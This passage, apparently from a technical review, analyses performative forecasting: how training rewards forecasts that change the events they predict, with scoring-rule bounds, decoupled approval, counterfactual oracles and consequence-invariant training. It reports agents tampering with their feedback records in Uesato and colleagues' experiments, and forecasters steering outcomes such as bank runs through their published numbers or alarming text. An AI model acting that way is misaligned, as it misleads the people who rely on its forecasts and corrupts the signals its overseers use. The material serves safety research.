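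In the example with probability 0.2 + 0.2p + 0.2m, suppose again that each report moves readers' expectation 5% of the way towards the reported value. A developer compares reports 0.1 above and 0.1 below 1/3, starting each time with readers who expect 1/3. After 10 reports, expectations have moved 40% of the way, and the two-point estimate of the gradient is 0.093 even with unlimited data. After 50 reports, they have moved 92% of the way, and the estimate is 0.128, close to the full gradient of 0.133. If the developer alternated between the two reports after every event, the estimate would be about 0.07, barely more than the 0.067 that REINFORCE gives by varying only the published forecast.

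## What the influence term does to accuracy, and how to train without it

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Most later work on scoring rules kept it. Oesterheld and colleagues drop it and ask how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be.

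### How inaccurate the optimal forecast can be

The proof that an inaccurate forecast can have a lower expected Brier loss than the only stable forecast starts with the response f(p) = p. Under this response, every forecast is accurate, but those near 0 or 1 have the lowest expected loss. The proof then changes the response slightly so that only one forecast remains stable. With f(p) = 0.9p + 0.04, for example, the only stable forecast is 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.24. A forecast of 0 is inaccurate, because the event then happens 4% of the time, but its expected loss is only 0.04.

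The size of the error follows from the gradient. At an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the direct and influence terms sum to zero, and rearranging them gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

The error is the slope of the response multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. If the optimal forecast is 0 or 1, the error can be smaller than this but not larger. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version for any smooth, strictly proper rule and any number of outcomes. With two outcomes, their bound is

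|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |g(p)| / g′(p),

where g(p) measures how fast the expected score of an accurate forecast changes with p, and g′(p) is the sharpness of the penalty for small errors. If the slope never exceeds some L below 1, dividing the largest possible error by 1 − L also bounds the distance between the optimal forecast and the stable one.

In the worked example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p and the optimal forecast is 0. The first bound limits the error to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the actual error, since the event happens 20% of the time. The second limits the distance from the stable forecast to 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and the stable forecast is 1/3. No other linear response with a slope of 0.4 produces a larger error. The table gives the worst case for several slopes, calculated from the Brier formulas.

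| Slope of f | Largest error of the optimal forecast | Largest distance from the stable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.4 | 20 points | 33.3 points |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 50 points |
| 0.8 | 10 points | 50 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with linear responses. Their bounds were exact for slopes up to one half, and the error shrank for steeper slopes. But a forecast with a small error can still have a large effect on the event. With a slope of 0.8 and a stable forecast of 50%, a forecast of 0% is only 10 points too low, but it reduces the event's probability from 50% to 10%.

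They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear responses. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the runs had distances above 0.138. The average distance between the optimal forecast and the stable forecast was 0.152.

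The bound based only on the steepness of the response exceeded the actual error by 0.404 on average. A bound that also uses the optimal forecast's distance from a uniform one exceeded the error by only 0.064, but nobody can compute that bound until the forecaster has reported. The position of the stable forecast affected the error more than the steepness of the response did. These averages describe randomly drawn responses, so they don't predict the error of any real forecaster.

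### Scoring rules that keep the error small

The general bound is a reason to choose a rule with a small ratio g(p)/g′(p). For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential rule can make the error as small as the developer likes, if the developer knows a limit on the slope of the response. If g(p) = e^(kp), the ratio is 1/k everywhere. With k = 40 in the worked example, the optimal forecast is 35% and the event then happens 34% of the time.

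However, this rule penalizes errors very unevenly. With k = 40, a small error near 2/3 is penalized nearly 800 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2, so a model trained on this rule may forecast poorly where the penalty is small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such an accuracy guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the influence is slight, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to it.

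Chan models an event that drifts towards the forecast, and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in that model. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Chan assumes particular forms of response to the forecast.

An almost perfectly accurate forecaster may still choose between outcomes. In the bank-run example, under an exponential rule that limits the error to one point, a forecast of about 91% has the best expected score. That forecast is nearly accurate because it causes the run. Under the mirror image of that rule, which has its largest penalties near 0, the forecast with the best expected score is about 9%. A developer who knows which outcome is safer could choose the rule that favours it, but would then be using the scoring rule to decide whether the bank fails.

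### Whether to want the optimum

Izzo and colleagues, and much of the later work on performative gradients, treat the performatively optimal model as the goal. An operator bears the losses that follow deployment, so good results on earlier data are of little use if the deployed model makes matters worse.

Treutlein and Hudson object to this goal for forecasters because an optimal forecast usually misstates the event's probability, which gives people who rely on it worse information for their decisions. Training also favors some outcomes over others, which may serve no purpose that anyone intended. Treutlein and Hudson therefore prefer a stop-gradient, which leads to accurate forecasts. When several forecasts would be accurate, the starting point and the details of the search determine which one training reaches.

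The two positions partly concern different losses. In the pricing example, the loss is negative revenue, so a higher loss means the shop takes in less money. A price also can't be true or false, so the shop has good reason to include the influence term.

The Brier loss of a published probability measures how close the forecast was to the outcome, not whether the outcome was good. In the worked example, a forecast of 0 beats the accurate 1/3 only because publishing it makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict. That is welcome if the event is a disease outbreak, but not if it is a successful peace negotiation. Predictability can itself be valuable. An electricity supplier, for instance, can keep less capacity in reserve when demand varies less, but then the loss should measure the cost of that reserve.

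Including an outcome's harm in the loss can reverse which outcome the forecaster steers toward. With Brier loss alone, the newspaper in the bank-run example does best by printing that a run is certain. If each run also adds 1 to the loss, printing 100% has an expected loss of 1.00, while the best forecast is about 2%, with an expected loss of 0.16. Runs happen about 8% of the time when the newspaper prints 2%, compared with 95% when it prints 100%.

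This does not fully answer Treutlein and Hudson's objection, because the newspaper still prints 2% for a risk of 8%. The conflict is sharper when warnings prevent harm, so that higher forecasts make the event less likely. With the response f(p) = 0.467 − 0.4p, the stable forecast is 33%. Minimising Brier loss alone gives a forecast of 37%, and the event then happens 32% of the time. If each event adds 1 to the loss, the forecast that minimises the total is 48%, and the event happens 27% of the time. The exaggeration prevents some harm in the short run, but readers who notice it may stop responding to warnings.

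Including the influence term is therefore justified when the loss measures real consequences and either the output is an action, such as a price, or the loss also counts the harm that a misleading forecast does to its readers. When the loss measures only accuracy, the term rewards the forecaster for changing the event in ways no one has evaluated, so it is better to leave the term out.

### Experimental evidence

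A limited search found no experiment that trained one forecaster by policy gradient and another by regression on outcomes that both could affect. The derivations and simulations of related methods are the basis for predicting that policy gradient would approach the performatively optimal forecast and regression a stable one. Izzo and colleagues simulated a similar comparison, between the direct term and the full gradient, but they estimated the influence term explicitly instead of sampling forecasts.

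*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in the data that the learning algorithm itself causes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such changes are often the purpose of training. The paper also finds an incentive for them in supervised learning whenever predictions affect later data, and calls pursuing it undesirable. Regression can have this incentive even though its update lacks the influence term, because changing the data would lower the loss whether or not the update accounts for that effect.

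### Publishing one forecast and scoring another

A developer who needs reward training, for example because the model writes its forecast as text, can still remove the influence term. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a method for agents that can tamper with their own feedback. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy and carries out one. A supervisor scores the other, called the query, and the policy gradient update changes only the query's probability. Tampering by the executed action may inflate the score, but the inflation does not depend on which query the agent drew, so on average it does not favour any query.

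For a forecaster, the developer samples p and k independently, publishes p, and scores k on the outcome that follows. Since Y is 0 or 1, the Brier loss of k is

(k − Y)² = k² + Y(1 − 2k).

Y depends on the published forecast, not on k. If f̄ is the event's average probability over the forecasts the policy might publish, the average update uses the loss k² + f̄(1 − 2k) and treats f̄ as a constant. For a policy with mean μ, the gradient is 2(μ − f̄), which is the direct term. In the two-report example, the event happens a third of the time whichever report the training program scores. Both reports then have the same expected loss, so training does not favour the lower report.

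Uesato and colleagues' proof covers tampering that adds the same amount to every query's score. When a forecast influences the event, the change in Y affects the loss of k by an amount that depends on k, so their conclusion that training proceeds as if there were no tampering does not apply here. Decoupled training moves forecasts towards the event's probability given the forecasts people see, not towards its probability without any forecast. In the worked example, it ends at the stable forecast of 1/3.

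Decoupling has little downside here because one outcome is enough to compute the Brier loss of any forecast, published or not. This avoids a problem that Uesato and colleagues warn about, which is that supervisors may find it hard to judge actions the agent never took. With eight sampled answers per question, the developer can publish one at random and train on the other seven. This removes the influence term exactly, however the outcome responds to the published forecast, whereas the accidental cancellation by GRPO's group mean isn't exact for every response. Alternatively, the developer can publish the model's most probable answer and train on all eight samples, as long as that answer isn't the baseline when published forecasts are later compared.

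The experiments tested tampering with feedback rather than forecasting. In a simulated three-dimensional world, an agent collected apples and could corrupt its feedback by moving the physical blocks that recorded it. A network trained beforehand on the true rewards supplied the approval scores. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. The table shows their results on the main task, averaged over two training runs.

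| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning on recorded rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Policy gradient on approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on approval of an independent query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The second and third rows differ only in decoupling, which reduced tampering to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from it. But most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from replacing rewards with approval and giving no credit for later steps. An agent penalized for detected tampering still tampered in 84% of episodes, and its tampering went undetected in 46% of all episodes.

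The developer must sample the two complete answers independently, including any reasoning that readers see. If the model publishes one line of reasoning and then samples both numbers from it, the update still rewards the reasoning for its effect on the event.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that decoupling is also vulnerable to what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about the same action. Published reasoning can have this effect. In the earlier example, where the accurate forecast is 1/3 with the plain text and 1/6 with the reassuring text, decoupled training favours whichever text is already more common, as GRPO's group mean can. If the policy starts with the reassuring text in 90% of answers, the event's average probability is 0.183 and training makes that text more common still. If it starts with the reassuring text in only 10% of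 answers, the average is 0.317 and training eliminates that text. Uesato and colleagues similarly expect decoupling to remain effective if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the original design, in which a separate mechanism occasionally causes an "erasure event" that hides the answer from users. To apply this to a forecaster, the developer would withhold a random fraction of its forecasts, wait for the predicted events to resolve, and train only on the withheld forecasts. These cannot have affected their own outcomes, so the influence term is zero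 with any baseline.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they do not. The reward depends only on the second, so no causal path leads from the published answer to the reward, and the system gains nothing by making its answer come true.

The resulting forecast is generally not stable. In the worked example, if the event has a 25% probability without a forecast, the trained forecaster publishes 25%, and the event then happens 30% of the time. The gap can be much larger for warnings. If the event in the warning example has a 46.7% probability without a forecast, the forecaster publishes 46.7%, people take precautions, and the event happens 28% of the time. The published number still accurately describes what the risk would be if nobody acted. *Counterfactual Planning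 in AGI Systems* argues that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions like this.

A counterfactual forecast is much less useful when people need to know what will happen after everyone has read it. Without a published forecast, most drivers leaving a concert might take the main road. A counterfactual forecaster would report that the side road will be clear, and the drivers who acted on that report would congest it. Readers would need to know that the forecast describes what would happen if they had never received it.

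Training only on withheld forecasts also requires many more questions. If the developer withholds 1% of forecasts, each training example requires 100 questions. Turtel and colleagues trained on about 100,000 questions, so matching that number with withheld forecasts would take 10 million. Withholding more would speed up training but deprive more people of forecasts, which could be unacceptable in a hospital. The developer must also choose the withheld cases at random, because a model whose forecasts of important events are always published never learns about those kinds of events.

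In the version in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasure events happen only inside the system's planning model, so every real user gets an answer. However, the system must predict what would have happened if nobody had read that answer, and an error in the planning model becomes an error in the forecast.

Training on resolved historical questions meets the same condition without extra work, although the records may reflect the influence of other people's forecasts. Withholding a well-known forecaster's forecasts does not remove all of its influence either, because people may act on what they expect it to predict.

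Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can contain. Restricting a forecaster to a single number would remove influence through persuasive reasoning, but the influence term in the worked example would remain because the number alone changes the event.

### Keeping deployment outcomes out of the reward

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the exclusion from individual updates to the whole process that produces a model. It calls training *consequence-invariant* if the effects of deploying a model's answers are never a reason to reinforce or select that model. The training program fits the predictor to a fixed dataset, aiming for the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. The developer must also use fixed data to choose among its saved versions.

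The rule about saved versions prevents the problem shown by Treutlein and Hudson's example of a search over learning algorithms. Suppose one regression-trained forecaster usually published 0.233 and another 0.433. Keeping the one with the lower loss after deployment would select for influence, even though neither forecaster's own training included the influence term.

The rule forbids rewarding a predictor because its deployment produced particular outcomes, but Bengio and colleagues allow those outcomes into a later, larger dataset as ordinary observations, which the next predictor learns to explain. As with repeated refitting, such data can still carry the effects of earlier forecasts from one version to the next.

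They also define consequence-invariant training formally, using rearrangements of possible futures. A rearrangement qualifies if it leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities the predictor started from. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a point that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast if the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4.

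Every forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone cannot prevent steering. For example, a forecaster could hold the point near position 5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the point is left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is right of 5. Reward training would favour such extreme forecasts, because 1/4 and 3/4 have an expected Brier loss of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for 1/2. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images, so it cannot pull the point towards 5 from both sides. It could still pull the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

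People may still respond to the predictor's answers. In this design, the predictor estimates what would happen if the system published each possible forecast, and separate software then looks for a forecast that would remain accurate after publication. In the bank-run example, the predictor would have to learn the response f, and the software would find three such forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. It could choose 10% under an explicit rule that prefers the lowest risk of a run. If no forecast would remain accurate, the software can publish the one with the smallest error. Someone still selects the outcome, but they do so using a written criterion that others can inspect.

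This approach gives up a natural way to improve a forecaster by keeping whatever performs best in use. It also needs evidence about how people respond to forecasts, and historical records may contain little of it. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial opportunities for forecasts to influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Their full design also requires a dataset that separates established facts from claims people have made, and they do not start from a pretrained language model. The paper presents requirements and arguments but no finished training algorithm or experiments.

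Reward training on resolved questions appears to meet the informal requirement, since its rewards depend only on recorded outcomes. It is less clear whether such training meets the formal definition. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the informal requirement and the formal definition for future work.

Removing a reward for influence does not prove that training will never produce a predictor that seeks it. Bengio and colleagues therefore bound the probability of obtaining a dangerous predictor. It is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, multiplied by the most that training can increase this share. They argue that both quantities are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The theorem follows easily from an assumed limit on the increase, but nobody can compute either quantity directly.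 In one illustration, 10,000 independent errors that each occur in 1% of predictors would coincide with a probability of 10^(−20,000). But errors in a neural network can share a cause. A single learned tendency to underestimate risk could produce thousands of them at once. The theorem does not require independence, but without it the illustration gives little idea of the true share.

### Steering while searching for a stable forecast

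Treutlein and Hudson caution that a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient, their preferred alternative, may still change outcomes in order to find a stable forecast. They distinguish the training update from the trained model's reasoning when it answers a question. The update may not reward influence, but the model may still have learned to search for an answer that will be accurate once people read it.

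Such a search can favour some outcomes if the model also chooses the text around its number. Suppose that with a neutral text, a bank run is certain after any forecast below one half and impossible after any other forecast, so no forecast is accurate. With an alarming text, readers withdraw their money whatever the forecast is, and a run happens 95% of the time. A model that keeps searching until its forecast would be accurate once published would choose the alarming text and a forecast of 95%. It would cause the run only because the alarming text makes an accurate forecast possible.

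Decoupled sampling does not rule out this kind of search, because it changes which forecasts training reinforces but not how the trained model arrives at them. A counterfactual forecaster has less reason to search, since its target does not depend on what it publishes. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest forecasters would predict only things they cannot influence. For forecasters that can influence events, Treutlein and Hudson still prefer training with a stop-gradient.
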